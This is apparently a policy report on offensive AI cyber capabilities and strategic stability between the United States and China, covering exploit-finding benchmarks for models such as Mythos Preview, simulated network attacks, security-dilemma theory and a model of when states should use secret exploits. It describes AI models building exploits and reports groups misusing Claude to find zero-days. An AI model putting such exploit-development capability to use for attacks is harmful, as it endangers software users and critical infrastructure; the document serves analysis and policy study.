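# Sharing or jointly controlling offensive AI cyber capabilities between rival states: effects on stability

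## What offensive AI is and what sharing it could mean

An offensive AI cyber capability is an AI system that can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks, together with the computing power and people needed to run it. States have broken into each other's computers for decades, mostly to spy and occasionally to sabotage. For most of that time, they were limited by a shortage of very skilled people. In 2026 AI systems began doing much of the skilled work, and rival great powers, above all the United States and China, have reason to treat these systems as potential weapons. This raises an old arms control question about whether relations are more stable when one side has a weapon, when both have it, or when the two share it in some form.

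### The steps of a cyber operation

An operation usually starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner does not want. A flaw that the maker does not yet know about, and so has not fixed, is called a zero-day. The attacker next builds an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to break into or disrupt a system. The exploit gives access to a first machine, and from there the attacker normally has to move through the network, collecting passwords and privileges, to reach the target machine. The last step is the effect, such as copying files, altering data or shutting something down.

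Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises the AI company Anthropic, examined these steps in 2019 and 2020 and concluded that AI could in theory help with each. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, he called that conclusion "far more robust" now. Measurements from 2026 support it much more strongly for some steps than for others.

### Finding flaws and building exploits: Claude Mythos Preview

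On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and held it back from general release because it could be used to attack software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in a paragraph or so to find a security vulnerability, and let it work unaided. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. To spread the search, the researchers had the model rate a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug, then assigned each copy of the model a different file. A final copy judged whether the reported bugs were real and important enough to report.

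One find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. An attacker could send a number far outside the expected range and make the arithmetic wrap around. The system then took the number to be both below one limit and above another, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Carlini and colleagues put the total number of high- and critical-severity flaws across all projects in the thousands. Human experts reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at publication, so outsiders could check very little of this.

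Attackers have historically exploited just 5 to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, because building an exploit takes experts a lot of time. Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in its ability to build exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, although the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that an attacker would also have to cross. With no human help after the first request, Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of a file server.

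After several thousand scans of Linux, the model still could not turn any of the remotely triggerable flaws it had found into a working attack. It gained full control only when it already had access to the machine, by chaining two to four flaws together. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a wider sample, ExploitGym, a set of 898 known vulnerabilities that have since been patched. Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%) within two hours, with some protections switched off. The older Opus 4.6 managed 15.

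### Getting in, moving around, and causing an effect

Taking over a network requires more than breaking one program. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can do it using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes testing the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete it at all. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. In a later round, described in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), it completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of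 10.

By December AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted route to compromise. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while an older OpenAI model never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

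The conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The range ran automated protection software but had no security team to respond, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore strong evidence about movement inside a network but weak evidence about getting into one. Models also seem weaker at avoiding detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular, the model scored 100% on both simulated network attack and vulnerability research and exploitation, but only 52% on evasion, hardly better than its predecessor. It also did not break into fully hardened targets. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their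 own.

There is least evidence about the final step, the effect, partly because it depends on what a government wants. Buchanan would expect a state with a system like Mythos to use it for spying and for secretly gaining access in advance, more than for causing blackouts. The public record of state use is modest so far. Just Security reports that in 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations and got into only a handful.

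### Why the same system attacks and defends

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made it better at repairing flaws. Defenders, too, have to find flaws, and often have to exploit them to learn whether they matter. In the FreeBSD case, for example, building the exploit showed that a standard protection against this type of flaw did not cover the affected code. Someone who only read the source code might have assumed that the protection would stop an attack.

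Whether a tool is defensive or offensive depends largely on who runs it and whether they send the output to the software's maker or keep it. Companies can therefore only sort users, trying to separate defenders from attackers. Many defenders had found that ordinary models refused their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions in August 2026, days after delaying its stronger Astra model because of hacking abilities found in safety tests. Separating defenders from attackers is even harder with two rival states, since each wants to defend its own networks and get into the other's.

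### How software differs from a missile

Most of the theory about weapons and stability developed around nuclear missiles, which differ from software. One difference is that software can be copied. A state that hands over a missile has one fewer, but a state whose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) are copied still has the model and may never notice the theft. Whoever copied the weights can run the model too. A competitor without the weights can still train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. According to Just Security, Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly through distillation. Haigh, citing AISI, puts openly downloadable models four to six months behind the best, and expects them to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027.

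Software is also easy to hide. An exploit is a file, so satellites cannot photograph it as they can a missile silo. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it wanted to prove that it knew of software flaws it could not yet describe. It published hashes, short fingerprints computed from the secret documents, so that anyone could later check that the documents had existed in April. Carlini and colleagues concede that a hash proves nothing about what is in the file, which could be empty. A rival trying to count an arsenal of exploits would have even less evidence.

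A patch is a change to software that closes a vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. Once a target installs the patch, an exploit that took weeks to build can become useless overnight. But attackers can also learn from the patch where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025; it picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. Anyone slow to update is therefore worse off once the patch is out, including operators of systems that a state would least like to lose. Power plants and water systems often go years without updates, as the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks points out in Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*.

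A patch can stop one exploit, but the AI system that wrote it can still write others. "Sharing" could therefore mean several things. A state could give its rival a report of one flaw, a finished exploit, answers from a model that stays on the state's own computers, or the model's weights. The report may lose its value within days, but the state cannot take back the weights once it has shared them.

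### Two kinds of stability

Arms-race stability means that neither rival gains by building up faster. Suppose two states each run a thousand copies of an AI model that finds software flaws. If running ten thousand would find hundreds of flaws that the other side could not find or patch in time, both states have a reason to expand quickly, and the situation is unstable. They have little to gain from expanding quickly if the extra copies would mostly find flaws that both have already patched.

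Crisis stability means that neither rival gains by striking first in a crisis. For example, state A might have hidden access to state B's military network while a dispute over an island is getting worse. If A learns that B will install an update tomorrow that closes the flaw its access depends on, A has to use that access tonight or lose it. If B suspects this, it also has reasons to act early. This could happen even if both states had stopped building offensive capabilities years ago, so an arrangement between rivals has to address crisis stability as well as arms races.

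### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | State A holds | State B holds | Who can attack with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided advantage | A working capability | Nothing comparable | A |
| Parity | Its own capability | Its own, of about equal strength | Either, alone |
| Supervised access | The system, its weights and the power to cut B off | Permission to use it for limited purposes | A, and B only if the controls fail |
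| Joint control | A veto over use | A veto over use | Only both together |

In the spring of 2026, a company, Anthropic, came close to having a one-sided advantage in offensive AI cyber capabilities. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, told ChinaTalk that if only one attacker has such a tool and the defence does not know of the flaws, "it's pretty open season". In March the US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A company can hold a capability that its government does not fully control, and a rival state may not believe that the government lacks full control.

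Parity means separate capabilities of about equal strength, but even a short lag can create a large gap. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a rival six months behind could handle tasks only about 40% as long, and Mythos Preview later exceeded the trend. Two states with equal AI systems may also be unequally vulnerable, since one may depend far more on old, exposed networks.

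Under supervised access, one state or company lets a rival use its system for limited purposes while keeping control of it. Anthropic used this form of access in Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview to repair software, but Just Security points out that Chinese and Russian companies were not to have early access. A rival with supervised access would receive the model's answers but not its weights. The rival would also have to show the owner which of its own systems it was worried about.

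Under joint control, a capability can be used only if both rivals consent. For example, an AI system's weights could be kept in a data centre whose machines start only when both governments enter a key. Each state would presumably keep its own hackers, and perhaps a second AI system elsewhere, so a veto over the shared system would not let either state block all of the other's cyberattacks. Each would also have to worry about breakout, in which the other leaves the agreement or cheats on it to build or use a capability alone.

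Evidence about these arrangements comes from very different kinds of sources. Formal models predict what rivals would do given certain payoffs, so their predictions are only as reliable as the assumed payoffs. Tests like AISI's measure what an AI system can do, but not how a frightened government would respond to it. Wargames have people play the part of that government, but in a crisis with no real casualties. The events of 2026 provide real but partial cases. Arms-control history shows how real rivals bargained, but over hardware that they could often count.

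It is hard to establish whether any two rivals have ever jointly held an offensive cyber capability. Just Security and Goldstein discuss who gets access to Mythos Preview and what that means for international security, but neither describes such a case. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a government that had made such a deal with a rival would have good reason to hide it, including from its own allies.

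## How one state's offensive AI drives its rival's

The United States and China are each building offensive AI cyber capabilities, and each says they are for protection. This risks a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and lead it to respond in kind. Both states can end up less secure even if neither wanted to attack.

John Herz described the security dilemma in the 1950s, and in 1978 Robert Jervis set out two conditions that make it worse, as Nye, Kollars and colleagues recount in *Roundtable 10-6* (2018). The first is that attacking is easier than defending, which gives even a peaceful state reason to arm early. The second is that weapons for attack and defence look alike. A fortress is plainly defensive, but a state that buys tanks to protect its border looks much like one that plans to cross it. Jervis called the dilemma "doubly dangerous"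 when both conditions hold.

### Breaking in for defensive reasons

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applied this reasoning to computer networks, starting from how long an attack takes to prepare. A state can build a missile at home and aim it later, but to damage a particular power grid by computer, it usually has to get into the grid's network first, study it, and sometimes rehearse on a replica. The resulting weapon is hard to turn on a different target. A government that wants to be able to attack the grid in a future war therefore has a reason to break in now, even if it wants the option only as a deterrent.

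States also break into rivals' networks to protect themselves. In the 2000s, a group of Chinese hackers was getting into American networks. To learn more about the group, the US National Security Agency (NSA) traced it and broke into five of the computers it worked from. Buchanan, citing a document that Edward Snowden leaked, reports that the NSA's finds included the source code of the group's new tools and a list of future targets with biographies of senior White House officials. The NSA's defenders could use this information to recognise and block the group's next attempts.

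In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered how China would have interpreted this operation had it found out. Its security staff would have seen a foreign agency inside machines it had no right to enter. They could not have judged the intruder's intent from its behaviour so far, because access that lets someone copy files often lets them destroy files too. The attacks that wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does. The target therefore has to guess the intruder's intent, and Buchanan expects the guess to depend on how much the target trusts the intruding state, how important the network is, and how much the target fears hacking in general.

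### Why intrusions have rarely escalated

Jon Lindsay, one of the reviewers in Nye and colleagues, accepted this account of how hacking works but doubted that it leads to war. By 2018 no state had answered a cyberattack with a military strike. Most states that were attacked did nothing, imposed sanctions or retaliated quietly. Lindsay also cites Jacquelyn Schneider's study of wargames played by American officials and military personnel. Early in a crisis, the players avoided cyberattacks because such attacks seemed too provocative. Later, they preferred conventional weapons, which seemed more effective. Spies have a further reason to avoid sabotage, since a failed attempt reveals the methods they were using to gather intelligence.

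AI may weaken that last reason, because a state with a model like Mythos Preview could replace a lost exploit with little effort. But getting back into a network whose defenders are now on alert would still take time.

Rebecca Slayton, another reviewer, questioned the assumption that attackers have the upper hand. She thinks the offence-defence balance, meaning how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend, makes sense only for a particular pair of rivals, because a network connected to the internet is far easier to enter than an isolated one in a hostile country. She also cites Erik Gartzke's argument that an invading army depends more on its communications than a defending one does, in which case good hacking could make invasion harder. Officials who say that offence dominates are often asking for a bigger offensive budget, and security companies do better when their customers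 are frightened.

Buchanan agreed that attackers have no general advantage, but replied that leaders only need to believe in one to be afraid. In 1998 American officials feared that intrusions into military computers were the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers; the intruders turned out to be three teenagers and a twenty-year-old doing it for fun. Buchanan's reply convincingly explains how fear starts, but it makes the theory harder to test, because testing it then requires evidence of what leaders believe, which governments seldom publish.

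### What AI adds

Progress in AI is hard for a rival to see. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI capability is hard to count and tests are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead. Buchanan thought the most dangerous position was to know something, but not enough, about a rival's new capability. Anthropic put Beijing in roughly that position in April 2026 by announcing thousands of serious flaws, most of which the company could not yet describe.

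A halt in public releases can also raise suspicion. In May Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, told a closed parliamentary meeting that several Chinese companies had stopped updating their open models and might be continuing the work in secret. Investor.bg's *Китай може би вече разработва свой Mythos* reports this, citing Politico, which heard it from three lawmakers who were present. The companies may instead have wanted to charge for their best models.

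Dual use makes it hard for a state to reassure its rival. A government can promise to give up a particular weapon, but it can hardly promise to give up the general coding skill behind Mythos Preview's hacking. Even a defensive project can worry a rival. Project Glasswing gave a group of mostly American organisations a head start in repairing software, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions from April, covers how this put China at a disadvantage. Repairs to Linux also protect Chinese users once they update, but Glasswing's partners had little reason to check software that only China uses.

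Private companies own the leading models, and a rival may doubt that these companies are independent of their government. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, told Bloomberg that China worries about American AI companies sharing customers' data with the US government or military. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, which carried the report in August, also notes that Anthropic was then fighting a federal ban on its technology in court. American officials have similar trouble telling whether a product launch by Zhou Hongyi is marketing or policy, because he founded the Chinese security company 360 and also sits on China's top political advisory body.

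Individuals make it even harder to tell which operations are a state's, as Nina Kollars argued in the roundtable. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking group used Anthropic's Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. An American agency that found their work in its network might well have attributed it to the Chinese state.

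Leads in AI are also short, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* describes the White House's plan after Mythos as a race against time for American companies and agencies to repair as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. An intelligence agency could apply the same reasoning to attack and plant access in the rival's systems while the rival still cannot find the flaws. The state that is behind has reason to hurry because a gap of a few months looks small enough to close.

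### The American and Chinese record in 2026

Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the United States and China are both testing what the most advanced models can do in an attack, and that the NSA has begun testing Mythos. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide until it reached a settlement with the administration.

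The United States has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, arguing that the Chinese military would use them for AI. The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls have kept Chinese models from catching up, though the gap has narrowed since 2025.

American complaints about China mainly concern intrusions. *The Cyber Gap*, a September report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a decade in which Chinese hackers broke into American water, energy, telecommunications and transport networks and left dormant access behind. It concludes that China wants leverage in peacetime and the ability to cause havoc in a war. China routinely denies conducting offensive cyber operations. Martin also mentions leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform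 for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to help with them.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese groups have used AI in cyberattacks. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which saw state-linked Chinese groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. Lee also describes an intrusion in July in which up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The security company that analysed it could not tell which model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion but did not say who was responsible.

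There is less evidence about motives. In August, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, expressed part of this concern publicly. He wrote in an official journal that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that put China's critical infrastructure at risk. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China or mention China's own operations. His article also criticised foreign export controls and promoted Chinese AI abroad, so it is evidence of the fears Beijing wants others to see, and only indirect evidence of its actual fears.

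Zhou made this argument most bluntly in June, when 360 launched Tulongfeng, a tool for finding vulnerabilities, and a second tool for automated defence. Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Zhou warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems for flaws while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. This is the security dilemma as seen by the state that is behind, but Zhou was also promoting 360's new tools. He said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, 105 of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed, and Reuters could not verify either number.

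Two readings of the June order on Anthropic's models show how a defensive step can feed suspicion. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. O'Brien, citing that report in The Verge, adds that the White House had not confirmed it and that a public post by Trump's adviser David Sacks did not mention China. If the report is right, Washington was trying to keep a dangerous tool from its rival. According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, Zhou took the same order as proof that the United States wanted a monopoly and used it to argue that China needed its own deterrent.

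The dispute over copying AI models follows a similar pattern. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" efforts to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic warned that foreign labs could pass the copied abilities on to militaries and intelligence services for offensive cyber operations, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. On that view, copying is a matter of national defence even if a company does it only to sell a cheaper model. When the US Treasury secretary said in July that sanctions were possible, China's commerce ministry threatened to respond with "all necessary measures".

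On June 22 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, added to the alarm by warning that advanced AI would transform both attack and defence within months. According to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026), the three-page statement gave few details and mostly repeated standard security advice. It is evidence that the agencies were worried, or wanted others to be, but it reveals little about what either country could do.

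Ferren and colleagues recommend that the United States give priority to offensive operations against Chinese hacking campaigns and the infrastructure behind them, in order to protect American networks. Such operations may well do so, but Buchanan expected targets to misread operations of this kind, and officials in Beijing would have no way to check that the Americans inside their networks were targeting only the hackers.

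### How far apart the two countries' models are

How urgent this looks depends partly on how far behind China is. Most public estimates from 2026 put the gap at months, but they compare different things.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ferren, citing other estimates | China's leading models and the most advanced American ones | About 3 to 8 months |
| Ferren, Segal and Doshi (Ferren and colleagues) | The two countries' AI capabilities | "Only by months" |
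| Zhou Hongyi, in The Straits Times | "Base capability" of Chinese models | 20 to 30% |
| Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, in The Decoder | Arrival of a Chinese model in Mythos's class | Before the first quarter of 2027, so under 9 months after Mythos was announced |

Zhou's percentage can't be converted into months, and he benefited from a gap that was large enough to alarm people but small enough for his product to close. On some tasks there may have been hardly any gap. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. But Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model, and by the time a Chinese lab matches Mythos as it was in April, American labs will have stronger models.

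On AISI's February trend, a rival three months behind could handle cyber tasks about 64% as long as the leader's, and a rival eight months behind only about 31% as long. A cautious planner in Washington would assume that China is three months behind, and a cautious planner in Beijing would assume that it is eight months behind, so each could conclude from the same estimates that their own country has to speed up.

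The state with the best model doesn't necessarily have the stronger offensive capability, because computing power, skilled people and existing access to target networks matter too. The Chinese security company 360 tries to make up for weaker models by combining them with its security expertise and automated tools.

### Whether "arms race" is the right description

OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* (2026) argues that once one state shows what a new technology can do, its rivals follow. It also argues that states will invest mainly in offence because finding flaws helps attackers most, as they need only one while defenders have to patch every serious one. The first claim fits the events of 2026. The second is less certain, and Ferren expects AI to favour defenders if enough of them have access to it.

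*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found broad agreement that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Companies would build better coding models even if no army wanted them, and models that are better at coding are also better at hacking. Two countries with strong software industries could therefore develop similar offensive capabilities without either government reacting to the other.

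Some of the hacking also reflects ordinary modernisation, with intelligence services adopting better tools as they did with earlier software. In August the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind QScan, a scanning platform that Chinese contractors used for state clients. Lee notes that the group had been at work since 2018, long before AI agents could do the job.

Rendall and colleagues add that the two governments are not acting as if they were in a race. There is nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, they argue, and Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that almost all of the narrative that China is racing towards superintelligence comes from people associated with the United States. This is good evidence about superintelligence but weaker evidence about hacking tools.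 Zhou, who is not American, argued openly that China must match a specific American capability without delay.

Hatz also records the usual reply, that a broad technology race can contain a narrower arms race in military uses. This describes offensive AI better than either extreme. The companies are competing mainly for customers, but within that competition both countries are testing models for attack, and people close to each government cite the other's tools as a reason to build. The public record does not show that either government has spent more on hacking because of the other's AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could still happen, since China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe the United States already is.

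### Signs that would settle it

Timing would help distinguish an arms race from commercial progress. In an arms race, a state's spending on offensive units should jump after its rival's advances and slow when the rival does. Commercial progress should follow customer demand, chip supply and investment. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 11 weeks before 360 announced Tulongfeng, but 360 could have started work much earlier. The clearest case of one government responding to the other in 2026 concerned trade. China put export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon added Alibaba and BYD to its list of companies that it says support the Chinese military.

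Governments that are racing would probably also accept losses that a business would avoid. They would keep their best models for their own agencies, even when customers would pay well for them, and refuse to sell useful chips to the rival at any price. The evidence for this prediction is mixed so far. The June order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers but did not last, and the H200 chip sales are evidence against it.

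The skills a state trains its models in can be another sign of military preparation. A model that can stay hidden in a foreign power grid for years has little commercial use. The Chinese rehearsal platform would count as military preparation if the leaked documents are genuine, but the documents concern neighbouring countries and do not show that China built it in response to American AI.

What happens to the flaws may be the best sign of whether the work is meant for defense or attack. A business that sells protection usually wants its customers' software repaired, while a hacking unit wants some of the flaws left open. It would help to know how many of the 105 flaws that the Chinese authorities confirmed were reported to the software's makers, and how quickly, and the same for any flaws the NSA has found with Mythos.

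## When both rivals can find the same software flaws

A hacking unit that keeps a software flaw secret is relying on nobody else finding it. This was fairly safe while finding serious flaws took rare human skill, but it is less safe once a rival can run a similar AI model on the same code. A rival that finds the flaw can repair it, which stops the exploit from working on the rival's machines, or keep it secret and use it to attack. A state that expects this can report the flaw so that its own systems get patched, use the exploit before it stops working, or take the risk of waiting.

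Security researchers call it rediscovery when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) explains that American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw or report it, and that the likelihood of rediscovery is an important factor in that decision. Keeping a flaw is less risky if nobody else is likely to find it.

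### A model of when to use an exploit

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), worked out when a state should use a secret exploit, given that using it may reveal it and waiting may lose it. Each year the owner sees how much is at stake, which could be anything from a routine chance to spy up to a war. The owner knows how often high stakes occur but not when they will come. The model has four main quantities:

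- P, persistence: the probability that the exploit still works next year if the owner does not use it
- S, stealth: the probability that it still works next year if the owner does use it
- w, the discount rate: what a payoff next year is worth today, so that 0.9 means 90 cents on the dollar
- T, the threshold: the lowest stakes at which the owner will use the exploit

In a year when the stakes s reach the threshold, the owner gains G(T) on average and keeps a chance S of still having the exploit, so that year is worth G(T) + wSV, where V is the value of owning the exploit. In any other year the owner gains nothing and keeps the exploit with probability P, which is worth wPV. Weighting the two cases by how often the stakes reach the threshold, Pr(s ≥ T), and solving for V gives:

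V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of survival, so S = P/2. Suppose P is 0.9 and the owner acts on stakes of 3 or more. The stakes reach 3 in two years out of three, and the average gain in those years is 4.5, so the numerator is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The denominator is 0.19 + 0.27 = 0.46, so V is 3/0.46 = 6.52. Every other threshold gives a lower V.

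If P falls to 0.3, the best threshold is 1 and the exploit is worth only 4.05. The owner should use it at once, even when very little is at stake, because it will probably be gone by next year.

Stakes between states are more skewed than the rolls of a die. In most years there is little worth attacking for, but a few years bring a war. Axelrod and Iliev suggest representing this with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, but do not calculate the results. The last two columns below are this report's own calculation from their equation, using those stakes and the same w and S as before.

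| Persistence | Best threshold, stakes 1 to 6 | Value | Best threshold, stakes 1 to 32 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 6.52 | 16 | 24.6 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 5.27 | 8 | 17.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.52 | 4 | 14.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 4.05 | 2 | 12.3 |

When stakes are uneven, a state with a durable exploit should save it for the two most serious kinds of event, which occur in one year out of three, while a state with a short-lived exploit should use it in five years out of six.

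The equation implies that using the exploit is worthwhile when s is at least w(P − S)V, the future value the owner gives up by using it. Rediscovery lowers P and V, so the owner has less to lose. Writing about the growing trade in zero-days, Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more searching for flaws would lower persistence and lead states to use exploits sooner. AI models that search for flaws should have the same effect.

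Operations that need several flaws at once are even more fragile. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, used four zero-days. If each of four flaws independently has a 0.9 chance of surviving the year, the chance that all four do is only 0.66. At 0.6 each, it is 0.13. Axelrod and Iliev infer that Stuxnet had low persistence, and it was stealthy enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Under their model, both qualities favor early use, and Stuxnet apparently was used early. But they estimated these qualities after the event, so the case is more an illustration of the model than a test of it.

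### If AI can replace a used exploit

A state with a good AI model may also worry less about losing an exploit by using it. If the model can write a replacement before the next occasion, the state is as likely to have a working exploit after attacking as after waiting, so S = P. The second term in the denominator is then zero, and V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / (1 − wP). Only the numerator now depends on the threshold T, and it is largest when the state attacks on every occasion with a positive payoff, so immediate use is best for any value of P.

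The change begins before replacement is perfect. In Axelrod and Iliev's figures, with persistence at 0.8 and stakes ranging from 1 to 6, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold for use from 3 to 1.

AI can thus lower the threshold in two ways, with different effects in a crisis. A state that fears rediscovery has to hurry, because it may have no exploit left when it most wants one. If a state can replace its exploits, it has little reason to hold back but also no need to hurry, since it will still be able to attack next month. In practice, replacement will be slower than the equation assumes, because getting back into an alerted network takes time.

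### What the model leaves out

In the worked examples, an attack always brings a gain, however small. Real attacks also bring losses, such as retaliation, sanctions or the exposure of methods that spies were using. If each attack loses the attacker 10 on the scale from 1 to 32, the same equation gives a best threshold of 16 whether P is 0.9 or 0.3. The lower P reduces the exploit's value from 14.4 to 6.0, but the state does not attack any earlier. Whether rediscovery leads to earlier attacks therefore depends heavily on how much the attacker loses by attacking, which the model takes as given.

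The model also has only one decision-maker. Axelrod and Iliev say that a version with two sides, each able to attack the other, would be a useful extension. It would change, among other things, the meaning of persistence. State A's exploit stops working if state B finds and repairs the flaw A is using, but it keeps working if B saves the flaw for its own use. Two states could both know about a flaw in the same router for years, each believing that only it knew.

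In the model, the owner can use the exploit or wait, but can't patch the flaw. Suppose an attack through the same flaw would do 10 points of harm to the owner, using the same units as the 1-to-6 scale. Keeping the exploit is then worthwhile only if the chance that the rival attacks through the flaw is below about 65% for a durable exploit, worth 6.52, or about 40% for a short-lived one, worth 4.05. Rediscovery makes the exploit less valuable and the rival's attack more likely, both of which favour patching. How well patching works depends on how quickly operators install the fix, which Axelrod and Iliev also leave to later research.

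### How often people rediscovered flaws before AI

The best-known older figures, which are useful as history, come from Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's 2017 RAND Corporation study of a private collection of zero-day exploits. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) reports that the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average and that outsiders found 5.7% of the flaws per year. If the risk of an exploit expiring were the same every year, a 6.9-year life would correspond to a persistence of about 0.86. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the risk of discovery was below 1% in the first 90 days, but that 40% of the flaws became public over the life of the collection.

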